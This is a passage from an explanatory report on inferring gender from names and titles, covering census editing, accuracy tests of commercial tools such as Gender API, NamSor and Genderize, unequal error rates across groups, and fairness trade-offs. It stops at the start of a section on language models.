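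The starting level is uncertain. Lofquist (2015), in *Using Names to Improve Measurement of Same-sex Married Couples*, also applied the first-name index to the 2013 survey, and judged that only 16% of the married couples recorded as same-sex were probably not of the same sex. The names of another 16.5% were inconclusive. Walker and colleagues say they are more interested in the change over time than in the exact levels, and the improvement is large with either figure for 2013.

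When a couple's answers conflict and nobody corrects them, the Bureau still uses the sex that a person's first name implies, if it can, to decide which answer to change. For example, if John reports Mary as his opposite-sex spouse but both are recorded as male, the Bureau changes Mary's sex to female. In 2019 the Bureau changed the sex of about 331,000 adults, and the relationship of about 226,000, to make couples' answers consistent. If one partner's sex is blank, it also considers the other partner's sex and the type of couple they reported. This resembles the old inference from "my wife" to a male speaker, but the couple have said whether they are of opposite sex, so the Bureau doesn't have to assume it.

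The new question still has gaps. The sex question offers only "male" and "female", and Walker and colleagues acknowledge that couples may struggle to match their answers if one partner prefers neither. The Movement Advancement Project's *Understanding the 2030 Census and the American Community Survey* points out that the census has never asked directly about sexual orientation or gender identity. Census figures therefore identify same-sex couples who live together, but not gay people who live alone.

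### Titles

The title "Mr" describes a man, and "Mrs", "Miss" and "Ms" describe a woman, but "Dr" and "Professor" describe only a qualification or a job. To infer gender from "Dr" or "Professor", software has to make an assumption about who holds such positions, much as it needs an assumption about couples to infer a speaker's gender from "my wife".

In 2015 a paediatrician in Cambridge, England, couldn't get into the women's changing room at her gym, a branch of PureGym. The door code depended on the member's recorded sex, and the chain's computer system had treated everyone with the title "Dr" as male. The gym could have asked for her sex when she joined instead of guessing it from her title.

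Genderify, a service that launched in July 2020, guessed gender from names and other text. The Verge reported that it gave "Meghan Smith" a 60.4% probability of being a woman, but "Dr. Meghan Smith" a 75.9% probability of being a man. Adding the title multiplied the odds of a man by almost five, which would be reasonable only if men with this name, or men in general, were nearly five times as likely as women to be called "Dr". The service rated the word "professor" alone as 98.4% male. Users posted examples like these online, and the company closed the service within days.

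Software can also infer the wrong age from a title, even when it gets the gender right. On 21 July 2020 a TUI airliner took off from Birmingham for Majorca about 1.2 tonnes heavier than recorded in its paperwork. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch traced the error to newly upgraded software, which had treated 38 women with the title "Miss" as children, counting each as 35 kg instead of 69 kg. The programmers had worked in a country where "Miss" is used for a girl and "Ms" for an adult woman.

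## How accuracy is measured and what the tests found

A tool that guesses gender from names can fail by giving a person the wrong label or no label. Researchers differ in how they count missing labels when they calculate accuracy, so the same tool can look excellent in one paper and poor in another.

### Four measures

Testers score a tool by comparing its answer for each person with the reference label, which produces six counts. In the table below, the first letter is the reference label and the second is the tool's answer (f for female, m for male, u for unknown).

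| Reference label | Labelled a woman | Labelled a man | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | ff | fm | fu |
| Man | mf | mm | mu |

Let *L* be the number of people with a label (ff + fm + mf + mm) and *N* the number of people in the test (*L* + fu + mu). Santamaría and Mihaljević use four measures that Wais proposed in 2016:

- Total error rate = (fm + mf + fu + mu) / *N*
- Misclassification rate = (fm + mf) / *L*
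- Unclassified rate = (fu + mu) / *N*
- Directional error = (mf − fm) / *L*

The directional error is the percentage of labelled people whom the tool labels as women minus the percentage who are women, in percentage points. It is positive if the tool labels more men as women than women as men, and negative if it does the opposite.

The other three measures are the unclassified rate *U*, the misclassification rate *M* and the total error rate, which equals *U* + (1 − *U*) × *M*. A tool that rarely gives a wrong label can therefore have a high total error rate if it leaves many people unlabelled.

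Sebo (2021), in *Performance of gender detection tools*, tested four tools on 6,131 physicians working in Switzerland. Three were the commercial services Gender API, NamSor and Genderize (genderize.io), and the fourth was Wiki-Gendersort, a free program.

| Tool | Misclassification rate | Unclassified rate | Total error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender API | 1.5% | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| NamSor | 2.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% |
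| Wiki-Gendersort | 2.2% | 4.5% | 6.6% |
| Genderize | 1.5% | 16.4% | 17.7% |

Genderize ties for the lowest misclassification rate but has by far the highest total error rate. The more relevant figure depends on what the user will do about missing labels. Someone who looks up every unlabelled physician by hand would have 1,007 searches to do after using Genderize and none after NamSor.

The directional error can mislead when a group has many more men than women. In Santamaría and Mihaljević's test, NamSor labelled 132 of 3,811 men as women and 94 of 1,968 women as men. Its directional error was +0.7%, which suggests a tilt towards labelling people as women. But it was more likely to mislabel a woman than a man, with error rates of 4.8% for women and 3.5% for men. The directional error can also be zero however many mistakes a tool makes, as long as it mislabels equal numbers of men and women.

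### The marathon study

In *Performance of name-to-gender inference*, Sebo, Shamsi and Wang (2026) took their reference labels from marathon results, which give each runner's name, nationality and self-reported gender. They collected the first 1,000 women and the first 1,000 men to finish the 2025 marathons in New York, Berlin, Paris, Shanghai, Tokyo and Dubai. Only 381 women finished in Dubai, so they added 619 from Abu Dhabi. They dropped one man whose name was missing. The remaining 11,999 runners came from 137 countries, most often China (17%), the United States (16%) and France (13%).

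The researchers ran the names through three services in January 2026. Gender API and Genderize received only the first name, while NamSor also received the surname, because the researchers wanted to test each service at its best. If a service returned no label, they tried again with the surname in place of the first name. These are the results without information about nationality:

| Tool | Total error rate | Women misclassified | Men misclassified | Directional error |
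|---|---|---|---|---|
| NamSor | 4.8% | 5.1% | 4.5% | −0.3% |
| Genderize | 8.0% | 9.4% | 6.3% | −1.5% |
| Gender API | 8.7% | 12.1% | 4.7% | −3.7% |

The researchers decided in advance to call a tool accurate if its total error rate was below 10%, and all three passed. They describe this limit as a practical benchmark rather than an established standard. It also doesn't account for how the errors are distributed. Gender API passed even though it misclassified about one woman in eight, and its labels would put women at 46% of the runners instead of 50%.

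Error rates differed much more between regions than between tools. NamSor's total error rate was 12.8% for runners from Asia and 0.4% for runners from Europe. For Gender API the figures were 18.6% and 2.4%, and for Genderize they were 17.3% and 2.4%.

Error rates also varied widely within Asia. NamSor misclassified 23.3% of the Chinese runners and 10.8% of the South Koreans. Some of the highest rates, such as Genderize's 50% for Singapore, are less certain because the researchers reported every country with at least 20 runners, and in a group of 20, one mistake changes the rate by five percentage points.

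China's figure is more reliable because it comes from 2,052 people. It implies about 478 errors, or 83% of all the errors NamSor made, although Chinese runners were 17% of the sample. Without the Chinese runners, NamSor's total error rate falls from 4.8% to 1.0%.

Telling the services each runner's nationality reduced errors only slightly. Gender API's total error rate fell from 8.7% to 7.5% and Genderize's from 8.0% to 7.5%, while NamSor's stayed at 4.8%. NamSor may have had less to gain because it already uses surnames to infer a name's origin. Knowing the country also can't restore the information lost when Chinese names are written in Latin letters.

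Adding a country made one service slightly more accurate and another slightly less accurate in a second test. *Inferring gender from first names* (VanHelene, Khatri and colleagues, 2024) tested the services on about 25,000 cancer trial authors. With the country added, Gender API's share of correct labels rose from 95.8% to 96.0%. Genderize gave fewer wrong labels (2.1% of authors instead of 2.6%) but left more people unlabelled (2.5% instead of 1.2%), so its total error rate rose. The researchers used the country where each author worked, which is a weaker guide to naming customs than a runner's nationality.

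### What a threshold costs

Each of the three services reports a confidence score with its label, and many researchers accept only labels above a chosen threshold. Sebo and colleagues measured the effect of doing this. When they accepted only NamSor labels with a confidence of at least 90%, its misclassification rate fell from 4.8% to 1.1%, but its total error rate rose from 4.8% to 21.7%. The formula linking the measures then gives an unclassified rate of about 21%. In numbers of runners, the change looks like this:

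| Result for the runner | No threshold | 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 11,422 | About 9,400 |
| Wrong label | 577 | About 100 |
| No label | 0 | About 2,500 |

A threshold can never reduce the total error rate, because that measure counts a missing label as an error. Withholding a wrong label leaves the rate unchanged, and withholding a correct one raises it. The rise to 21.7% therefore reflects the correct labels this threshold withheld, roughly four for every wrong one, and doesn't show that thresholds are a mistake. On these figures, the threshold is worthwhile only if a wrong label does more than about five times as much harm as a missing one.

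Santamaría and Mihaljević build this kind of judgement into a weighted error rate, which counts a missing label as a chosen fraction of a wrong one. They also searched for the settings that gave the fewest wrong labels while leaving less than 25% of people unclassified. For Gender API, the best settings required a confidence of about 90% or more and at least 40,000 records of the name. These settings gave a misclassification rate of 0.9%, compared with 5.0% when every label was accepted.

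Sebo and colleagues warn that thresholds leave a disproportionate number of Asian people unlabeled, which can distort any count based on the remaining labels. Thresholds can also exclude a large part of a dataset. *Quantifying Attrition in Science* (2024) required a NamSor score of at least 0.85, which kept 21.5 million of its 34.6 million authors.

### Whether the confidence scores can be trusted

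A confidence threshold works well only if labels with high scores are right more often than labels with low scores. This is barely true for Chinese names in Latin letters. In Sebo's test of 20,000 such names, Gender API's average confidence was 83% when it was right and 81% when it was wrong. NamSor's averages were 78% and 76%. A threshold would have removed many labels without doing much to separate right labels from wrong ones.

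The scores can also be too high for a particular group. In *Entering the Elite, But Remaining Outside Its Core?*, Kwiek (2026) used Genderize with a 90% threshold to classify 465,707 of the world's most cited scientists. To check the labels, a person who could not see Genderize's answers looked up 300 of the scientists and found clear evidence of gender for 259.

| Genderize's confidence | Labels that matched the manual check |
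|---|---|
| 99% or more | 99% |
| 95% to just under 99% | 85% |
| 90% to just under 95% | 76% |
| Below 90% | 79% |

Labels just above the threshold were no more reliable than those below it, although the lower bands contain only about 50 people each. Most of the errors were men labelled as women. The manual check found 28 men among 130 scientists whom Genderize labelled women, but only three women among the 129 labelled men.

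One likely cause is that only about a fifth of these scientists are women. Suppose 92% of the people with a certain name are women in a population split evenly between women and men. In a group like this one, only about 74% of the people with that name would be women. Genderize would still return 92%, and the label would pass the threshold.

*Researcher Population Pyramids* (2025) sets a separate confidence threshold for each of 61 countries, raising it until the labels reach a target accuracy on test data from that country. If no threshold meets the target, it requires 99.99% confidence. Separate thresholds account for the fact that labels with a 90% confidence score can be more accurate in one country than in another, such as Italy and China, but they can leave very few people labeled in the countries where names are hardest to classify.

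### Why the best tool keeps changing

Santamaría and Mihaljević published the first large comparison of these services in 2018. They tested them on 5,779 people with a reference label of woman or man, from the larger collection described earlier. Gender API had the lowest total error rate, 7.9%, followed by NamSor with 12.8% and Genderize with 14.3%. Gender-guesser, a free program with a small, carefully checked list of names, had the lowest misclassification rate, 2.6%, but left 20.1% of people unclassified.

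Gender API also came first in Sebo's Swiss test in 2021, but last in the marathon study. One reason is that the services change. When VanHelene and colleagues ran the 2018 names again in November 2023, the total error rate was 7.5% for Genderize and 7.2% for Gender API. *Comparative analysis of automatic gender detection from names*, which tested NamSor and ChatGPT on the same people, reported a rate of 7.0% for NamSor. The wide gaps of 2018 had almost disappeared. However, the names and labels have been public since 2018, so a company could have added them to its data, which would make its service look more accurate on this test than it is on new names.

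VanHelene and colleagues conclude that both Genderize and Gender API improved. The evidence is strong for Genderize but weak for Gender API. They give Gender API's original accuracy on the 2018 names as 87%, but the counts in the 2018 paper give 92.1%, close to the 92.8% in their own test. On the Swiss physicians, Gender API scored 98.2% in 2021 and 98.0% in the new test.

The formatting of names also affects how the services rank. VanHelene and colleagues entered names like Jean-Pierre with a hyphen, with a space, as one word, and as "Jean" alone. Genderize gave no label to any two-part name written with a space and did best when the parts were joined, while Gender API did best with the space. About 10% of the names in the Swiss data contained spaces, which helps to explain why Genderize left so many physicians unlabelled. When Sebo passed the unlabelled names to Gender API or NamSor, either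 service labelled 97% of them correctly.

In their main test, VanHelene and colleagues wrote every two-part name as one word. Genderize was correct for 96.6% of 32,968 authors and Gender API for 96.1%, but the researchers acknowledge that this format contributed to Genderize's small lead.

Which tool is more accurate can also depend on the language. *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) checked 200 Persian names by hand and found that Genderize was right for 95% and NamSor for 86%. On English names, the two were almost equal. In the marathon study, NamSor was more accurate than Genderize.

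A fair comparison must also test each tool on the same people. Otherwise, a tool that skips hard names will seem more accurate than one that attempts them. On the Chinese names that Pipal and colleagues tested, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the majority gender for 85% of the names it labelled, compared with 70% for Genderize. But Haiku labelled only 8% of the names, and on the 735 that both tools labelled, their scores were identical.

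### Tests that use guesses as the answer key

Few tests use self-reported gender. Researchers usually infer each person's gender from names, photographs, biographies and pronouns on the web. If they rely on the same clue as the tool, the test becomes circular.

Suppose a tool guesses the gender of 100 people from their first names and is wrong about ten of them. Researchers who ask all 100 people their gender will find an error rate of 10%. But if the researchers also guess from first names and make the same mistake about six of those ten, they will count only four errors. For example, if both the tool and the researchers take an Italian man called Andrea for a woman, the tool's guess will be counted as correct.

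Several well-known tests have this weakness. In Santamaría and Mihaljević's test, the people who labelled the medical authors looked at the forename first. The reference labels that VanHelene and colleagues call a "gold standard" came partly from an automatic list of typical men's and women's names, such as John and Rebecca.

Reference labels based on photographs cause a similar problem when the tool being tested also uses photographs. *Inferring Gender from Names on the Web* (Karimi, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) used reference labels based on CVs, pictures and institutional websites. One of the methods it tested searched Google for images of each person's name and ran face-recognition software on the results. Pictures therefore influenced both the method's answers and the labels used to check them. Even when a tool uses only names, a label based on a photograph records perceived rather than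 self-identified gender.

*Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026) compared the tool genderComputer with crowd workers who saw only the names. They agreed in 84% of cases. The workers disagreed with the tool about 18 of the 44 names it was expected to recognise as women's, but the researchers looked into these and found that the tool was right about nine. Circular labels, inferred from names alone, can therefore make a tool look worse than it is as well as better, because the labellers have their own biases.

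Correcting labels can also introduce bias. Santamaría and Mihaljević rechecked 74 of the people whom all five of their tools had apparently misclassified, and changed 46 labels. Each change may well have been right. But they did not search in the same way for people whom the tools and the original labellers had all got wrong, so the check was more likely to lower the error rates than to raise them. The effect is small, at most 0.8 percentage points of the total error rate.

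Leaving out people whose gender is hard to determine has a larger effect. Santamaría and Mihaljević excluded 1,297 of their 7,076 people because the labellers had not found enough evidence of their gender. Karimi and colleagues removed ambiguous names before testing. VanHelene and colleagues had not yet determined the gender of 4,360 authors, 46% of whom worked in South Korea, China, Singapore or Taiwan, compared with 3% of the authors in the test. The researchers call their results a likely "best-case scenario".

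The published tests can't show how much circular labels lower error rates overall, because the tests also covered different populations. Gender API had a total error rate of 1.8% for Swiss physicians with self-reported gender and 3.9% for cancer researchers with labels partly based on names. Circular labels should have lowered the second figure, but the cancer researchers came from a much wider range of countries.

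### Why a result does not carry over

The marathon results show how much an error rate depends on who is in the test. If NamSor performs as it did for the marathon runners, its expected total error rate for a group in which a share *s* is Chinese is 23.3% × *s* + 1.0% × (1 − *s*). This gives 1.0% for a group with no Chinese members, 4.8% for the marathon sample and about 12% for a group that is half Chinese. NamSor would fail the researchers' 10% test in any group more than about 40% Chinese.

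Even two tests of Chinese names can give very different results. NamSor's total error rate was 53% in Sebo's earlier test, more than twice its rate for Chinese marathon runners. The earlier test counted each name once, however rare, while the marathon study counted people. The earlier test also listed names used by both women and men under each gender, so a tool that gave such a name one label was bound to get one of the two entries wrong. NamSor may have improved between the tests as well.

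Researchers nevertheless often cite a low error rate from one population to justify using a tool on another. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do more heads imply better performance?*, chose NamSor for a study of scientific teams partly because it had misclassified only about 2% of the Swiss physicians. They then compared its labels for 384 names in their own data with labels that earlier researchers had assigned by hand. The labels agreed for 87.8% of the names, so the disagreement rate was about six times the error rate they had cited. Some of the disagreements may involve different people with the same name, but the check gives a better idea of the likely error in their data than the Swiss figure does. They then used NamSor's labels for 594,049 authors.

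Sebo and colleagues advise researchers to choose tools that have been tested on culturally similar populations, justify their thresholds and report the error rate they expect. Gautam and colleagues set a stricter standard, arguing that nobody can reasonably estimate the error in a new setting without asking people there about their gender, and that results without such a check should not be taken seriously. Researchers studying living people could often survey a random sample even when they can't survey everyone. For historical records, a survey is usually impossible, and a manual check like Kwiek's is the best available evidence, although that check left 41 of the 300 scientists without a label.

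## Whose gender is labelled wrongly

An overall error rate doesn't show which people are mislabelled. To find out, researchers need to know more about people than their names and genders, and few tests have collected more. The main exception is the survey by Lockhart and colleagues, who asked thousands of scholars about their gender, race, national origin, sexuality, disabilities and name changes, then compared the answers with the labels from four tools.

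### How the survey worked

The researchers searched the Web of Science for people who had written articles in sociology, economics and communication journals between 2016 and 2020, and found 139,882 email addresses. They wrote to all of them, offered no payment and sent two reminders. In all, 19,924 people took part, a response rate of 14%. The researchers discarded 16 responses that answered the identity questions with insults or jokes.

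Respondents gave their current gender as man, woman, non-binary or a description in their own words, and separately said whether they considered themselves transgender. Someone could therefore be a transgender woman, or non-binary without being transgender. Of the transgender respondents, 53% were non-binary, but only 36% of the non-binary respondents said they were transgender. The questions about race used US census categories, and 91% of respondents placed themselves in one, wherever they lived.

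The researchers then ran each name, as the Web of Science prints it, through four tools: genderize.io, the neural network M3-Inference, and the packages gender and predictrace for the programming language R. They accepted any label with a probability above 50%. They counted a label of "man" as an error if the person had not said they were a man, and likewise for "woman". Each tool's error rate covers only the people it labelled.

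The gender package had the lowest overall error rate, 4.4%, followed by genderize.io with 4.6%. The paper gives its detailed results for genderize.io, the most popular of the four, and reports the same general pattern for the others.

| Respondents | Wrong labels from genderize.io |
|---|---|
| Men | About 1.9% |
| Women | About 6.6% |
| Chinese men | 13% |
| Chinese women | 43% |
| Transgender people | 57% |
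| Non-binary people | 100% |

According to the paper, genderize.io was wrong 3.5 times as often for women as for men. The separate rates for men and women in the table are calculated from that ratio, the overall error rate and the size of each group.

For Chinese women, the tool did only slightly better than chance. The published percentages imply that they were about one in 40 of the people with labels but received about a quarter of the wrong labels. The other tools did no better. Pipal and colleagues report error rates for Chinese women of 43% to 76% across the tools in the survey.

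Lockhart and colleagues also repeated the analysis with a confidence threshold of 99%. Large differences between groups remained.

### Gaps that come from overlapping groups

Genderize.io was wrong about 57% of the 97 transgender people it labelled, and 92% of those errors were about non-binary people. About 51 of the 97 were non-binary, and a tool with only two labels is wrong about all of them. The other four or five errors were among about 46 transgender women and men, a rate of roughly one in ten. With so few people, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to more than 20%, so it's unclear from the survey whether the names of transgender women and men are harder to classify than other people's.

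Non-binary people also raise the error rates of the other groups they belong to. They account for 60% of the errors among people with disabilities, 52% among gay people and 30% among White people. Most of the errors for disabled scholars therefore come from the lack of a third gender label, so their high error rate is not in itself evidence that their names are unusual.

Among cisgender people (those who are not transgender), genderize.io was still wrong 60% more often for people with disabilities than for others. The researchers leave the reason to later studies. Part of this gap may also come from overlap between disabled and non-binary respondents, since most non-binary respondents did not call themselves transgender and so could have been counted as cisgender.

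The survey counts non-binary people separately, so errors about them don't contribute to the gap between women and men. Chinese scholars account for only part of the gap. By a rough calculation, leaving them out would lower the error rate to about 4.2% for women and 1.3% for men, so genderize.io would still be wrong about women roughly three times as often. First-name changes also matter, as the tool misclassified 9% of the women who had changed their first name but only 1% of the men who had.

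Other tests have found a similar gap. In the marathon study by Sebo and colleagues, Gender API misclassified women about two and a half times as often as men. VanHelene and colleagues report that every tool they tested misclassified fewer than 3% of men, while all but one configuration misclassified more than 3% of women.

But women don't always fare worse. In the survey, women made up 88% of the misclassified Vietnamese scholars and 76% of the Chinese ones, but only 46% of the Japanese ones. Pipal and colleagues' counts for a list of Chinese names in Latin letters show the opposite gap. Of the names it labelled, Genderize was wrong about roughly 24% of those used mostly by women and 35% of those used mostly by men. This may be partly because the list counts each name once, however many people have it.

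Such reversals make errors hard to correct afterwards. A researcher who adjusted every group's figures for a tendency to miss women would make some of the figures less accurate.

### How far the survey's results apply

The response rate was 14%, so the people who answered may differ from those who didn't. Lockhart and colleagues do not present their overall error rate as typical of other populations. They expect the rates for particular groups, such as Chinese women, to generalise better, because an overall rate changes with the mix of people in a dataset. That is plausible for errors caused by romanisation, which removes the same information from a name in any English-language database. It is less certain for groups whose names vary more from place to place. The results also predate improvements to genderize.io.

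Several groups are small. The gender results cover 76 Vietnamese and 67 Filipino scholars, and each group is smaller once split by gender. The paper gives no rate for groups of fewer than ten people, but in a group of ten, one error changes the rate by ten percentage points. Its figure of 8% for transgender men represents at most four people. The result for Chinese women is much more reliable because it is based on more than 400 people.

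The survey probably makes the tools look better than they are by leaving out people they could not label. The paper's test of race tools includes 1,157 Chinese scholars, but its test of genderize.io includes only 968. A few of the other 189 may have skipped the gender question, but most probably had names that genderize.io could not label. Counting a missing label as a failure would widen the gap between Chinese scholars and the rest.

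### Two standards of fairness

One definition of a fair tool is that it has equal error rates for different groups, such as women and men, or Chinese people and Italians. The survey shows that genderize.io does not meet this definition.

Another standard, called calibration, is that a probability should mean the same for every group. If a tool gives a 70% probability that certain people are women, 70% of them should be women, whether their names are Chinese or Italian. Researchers can use this standard to compare nationalities but not to compare women with men, because everyone in a group of women is a woman, whatever probability the tool gives.

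A tool can be perfectly calibrated and still have very unequal error rates across groups. Suppose a lookup table sorts names into three kinds, and two groups of 1,000 people have different mixes of those kinds.

| Kind of name | Share who are women, in both groups | People in Group A | People in Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly women's | 95% | 500 | 200 |
| Mostly men's | 5% | 500 | 200 |
| Shared | 40% | 0 | 600 |

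The table is calibrated, because each percentage is correct in both groups. Suppose the software gives everyone the more likely label, so it labels people with shared names as men. In Group A, it mislabels 25 of the 500 women and 25 of the 500 men, or 5% of each. In Group B, it mislabels 250 of the 440 women (57%) and 10 of the 560 men (2%).

The software applies the same rule to everyone, and no rule that uses only these names could make fewer errors. Group B has a higher error rate because more of its members have shared names. Nearly all of the group's mislabelled members are women because slightly more than half of the people with shared names are men.

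Real tools can fail both standards. On Sebo's list of Chinese names, for example, Gender API's confidence scores were far higher than its accuracy. Better data could correct the overconfidence, but the example shows it wouldn't make the error rates equal.

### What equal error rates would cost

The software could treat the shared names in Group B differently. It could lower the probability required for the label "woman" from 50% to 40% in that group, so that all 600 people with shared names are labelled women. It could instead label a random share of them women and the rest men, with the share set to make the two error rates equal. It could also leave them all unlabelled.

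| Treatment of shared names in Group B | Women with a wrong label | Men with a wrong label | Wrong labels in total | People without a label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All labelled men | 57% | 2% | 260 | 0 |
| All labelled women | 2% | 66% | 380 | 0 |
| 46% labelled women, at random | 32% | 32% | 316 | 0 |
| No label | 2% | 2% | 20 | 600 |

The lower threshold moves the errors from women to men and adds 120 more. Random labelling makes the two error rates equal but adds 56 errors. In a real list, where the share of women varies from name to name, a carefully chosen threshold could make the rates nearly equal without random labels, but it would still add errors, because some people would get the less likely label for their name.

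Leaving the shared names unlabelled removes most of the errors. Among the 400 people in Group B who still have a label, 5% of women and 5% of men have the wrong one, the same as in Group A. But the software now labels everyone in Group A and only two-fifths of Group B. Whether this is fair depends on whether fairness means only equal rates of wrong labels or also requires that Group B appear in the data.

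If the software labels everyone, equalizing the two groups' error rates would require making Group A's results worse. To raise Group A's error rate from 5% to Group B's 32%, the software would have to deliberately reverse about 30% of Group A's labels, which would not help Group B.

Separate thresholds also require information about which group each person belongs to. If the software has only a name, it has to infer the person's ethnicity before it can infer their gender. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* set a higher threshold for East Asian names, and could tolerate the missing labels because it could use photographs instead.

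### The argument that unequal error is unavoidable

Lockhart and colleagues argue that the disparities "cannot be eliminated with more data or better statistics". Their reasoning can be set out as follows:

1. Names indicate gender only through custom, and a tool sees only the name as the database spells it.
2. The names of some groups carry less information about gender than others, because more of them are rare or shared, or because romanisation has removed the clues.
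3. People with the same written name get the same label, so every group has a minimum error rate, which is higher where names carry less information.
4. The best tools are already close to the minimum.
5. Error rates will therefore remain unequal, however much data or computing power the tools use.

The first three steps are hard to dispute. The fourth is an empirical claim, and the evidence for it is weaker for some groups than for others. The conclusion also depends on the tool labelling as many people as it can, as accurately as it can. As the example shows, someone willing to accept more errors or more missing labels can make the rates equal. Lockhart and colleagues also note that designers can equalise error rates, though this generally lowers overall performance.

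The errors for non-binary people are unavoidable for a simpler reason: the tools have only two labels.

Agify, which comments on the survey from the industry's side, treats the gap as something for companies to close. It accepts that genderize.io works well for Western European names and says the tool's value to researchers depends on improving results for other populations. How much those results can improve depends mainly on the fourth step.

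### Whether the tools have reached their limit

Lockhart and colleagues take the claim about the limit from Van Buskirk and colleagues, who tested it mostly on academics with strongly gendered names. Du and Zhang call that conclusion one-sided because it rests mainly on languages written in the Latin alphabet. But they also infer a limit, because their own program improved less and less as they added records.

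Figures from Pipal and colleagues suggest that genderize.io is still well short of the best accuracy possible from names alone. For Chinese names that remain strongly gendered in Latin letters, with more than 80% of bearers being of one gender, genderize.io was right for 76% of the people whose names it labelled. A perfect tool would have been right for 93% of them, so about 17 percentage points of genderize.io's error were avoidable. For the most ambiguous names, a perfect tool would have done hardly any better than genderize.io.

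A better tool could therefore narrow the gap between Chinese and Western names considerably without closing it. Switching between existing tools doesn't seem to help much. *The Legibility Gap* repeated its comparison of names from different cultures with three other sources of gender labels, including genderize.io, and found much the same pattern with each.

### Adding information from the original script

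The first step of the argument assumes that the tool has only the spelling in the database, but a name's original script can give it more information. In the census test described earlier, a program that read Chinese characters had an error rate about a third lower than Du and Zhang's program, which read Latin letters. More information about each person can therefore reduce errors even when more records of other people can't.

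The better program's error rate of 18.5% is still far above the rates for most European names, so a large gap would remain. The characters are also often unavailable, which Lockhart and colleagues call more a matter of "the politics of language" than a technical problem.

Du and Zhang's results also show that a more accurate tool can have less equal error rates for women and men. Their program and NamSor both labelled everyone in the census sample, half of whom were women. The error rates below are calculated from the overall and directional errors they report.

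| Tool | Everyone | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| NamSor | 31% | 38% | 25% |
| Du and Zhang's program | 28% | 40% | 16% |

The new program made fewer errors overall because it misclassified men less often, but it misclassified women slightly more often. Du and Zhang suspect that its training data contained unequal numbers of women and men. If they are right, the gap comes from the data rather than from a limit on what names can reveal. More balanced data or a different threshold could shift some of the errors from women to men, though the total might rise.

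Lockhart and colleagues warn of a similar effect in tools that infer race. Developers often add a person's location or age to improve overall accuracy, but recent research suggests this probably makes error rates more unequal.

### Using local reference data

A lookup table built from the target population avoids the errors caused by using a different population. When Pipal and colleagues restricted genderize.io to its Chinese records, 81% of the labels it gave to women's names were correct, up from 76%. The restriction also left far more names unlabelled, so some women went from having a wrong label to having none.

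The choice of records can affect women and men differently even within one country. VanHelene and colleagues ran the R package gender with two sets of American data. It misclassified more than 3% of women with census records, as the commercial services did, but not with Social Security records. However, the package correctly classified only 86% of people with the Social Security records and 80% with the census records, compared with about 96% for the commercial services, so the lower rate of wrong labels for women with Social Security records is a poor reason to prefer it.

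Local data improve a tool's calibration by making its probabilities more accurate for each group, but they don't help it distinguish between people in the same population who share a name. In the example above, the table already had the correct percentages for Group B, and the software still misclassified more than half of the women in that group.

### A tool tuned for equal results

Guariglia Migliore and colleagues built a free program with fairness between women and men as an explicit goal. The program finds an author's full first name and looks up the share of women and men with that name in every country covered by the World Gender Name Dictionary. It averages these shares, weighting countries equally or giving more weight to those with larger populations, and labels the author only if the average exceeds a threshold.

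To choose the threshold, the team compared the program's F1 scores for women and men. The F1 score for women combines the share of women whom the program labels correctly with the share of its "woman" labels that are correct. A ratio of 1 means that the scores for women and men are equal. These are the results for 929 authors of conference papers, whose gender three people had checked by hand:

| Weighting and threshold | Accuracy | F1 for women | F1 for men | Ratio |
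|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries equal, 50% | 91% | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| By population, 50% | 81% | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| By population, 99% | 62% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

The scores for men and women are equal in the last row, but women gain nothing from this. Raising the threshold from 50% to 99% lowered the score for men from 0.90 to 0.79 and left the score for women almost unchanged. Both scores were much higher in the first row, where they were slightly unequal. The team chose the threshold with the best balance of accuracy and equality, and does not recommend the perfectly equal setting.

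F1 scores also depend on how many women and men are in the data, so equal error rates can produce unequal scores. The conference authors included 153 women and 768 men. If a tool misclassified 5% of each group, it would label about 145 women and 38 men as women. More than a fifth of the "woman" labels would be wrong, and the ratio of the women's F1 score to the men's would be 0.89. The team found ratios below 1 for nearly every tool and suspected bias in the underlying name data, but some of the shortfall arises because women are a minority in the sample.

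The program's advantage over existing tools is uncertain. On both of the team's datasets, its ratio was not significantly different from those of Gender API and ChatGPT. On 1,000 authors of papers about energy, it was the most accurate, at 85% compared with 77% to 79% for the others. However, that measure counted a missing label as correct for the 165 authors whose gender the human checkers couldn't determine. Among the remaining authors, the program was right for 87% and the other tools for 91% to 93%.

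The team advises users to choose a new threshold for each dataset, which means checking a sample of people by hand. It leaves separate thresholds for "woman" and "man" labels to future work. These thresholds would give users finer control over who is mislabelled, but they could not make a name shared by women and men any more informative about a person's gender.

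## Language models that guess gender from names

A language model can assign a gender from a name in two situations. A researcher may ask it whether Leslie is a man or a woman, and can then check, count or discard the answer. Or someone may ask for something else, such as a summary of an email about Leslie, and the model writes "he" although the email never mentions Leslie's gender. Readers of the summary may not notice that the model guessed.

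### How a name acquires a gender

A language model learns to associate names with genders by predicting text, and it contains no table of names and percentages. Developers train it to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in enormous amounts of text. After each prediction, they adjust the model's internal numbers to make the actual next word more likely. If the text reads "Mary said that she", the adjustment makes "she" slightly more likely after "Mary". After many such sentences, the model's numbers for "Mary" resemble those for other women's names, and the model can use them to answer a direct question about Mary's gender.

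The association between a name and a gender can outweigh an explicit statement of the person's gender. In *PaPaformer* (2025), several small experimental models continued the sentence "There was a little girl", and all of them used "She". When the sentence was "There was a little girl named Timmy", one of them called Timmy "He".

Alexopoulos, Lyons and colleagues (2023), in *Gender Inference*, looked for signs that ChatGPT had learned people's genders from pronouns in the news, using a list of 134,732 Olympic athletes. Newspapers write more about medallists, so such a model should do better on their names. Given full names and countries, ChatGPT had an F1 score for women of 96.7% among medallists and 95.2% among other athletes. But Genderize, which only looks up first names, had almost as large a gap (93.1% and 91.8%), and NamSor had a larger one. ChatGPT's gap may therefore have another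 cause, such as medallists coming more often from countries whose names are easy to classify.

A model also learns less about names that rarely appear in its training text. Alexopoulos and colleagues note that about 93% of the words used to train GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, were English. This fits the finding, mentioned earlier, that models' internal representations of Asian names contain less information about gender.

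### Early tests of ChatGPT

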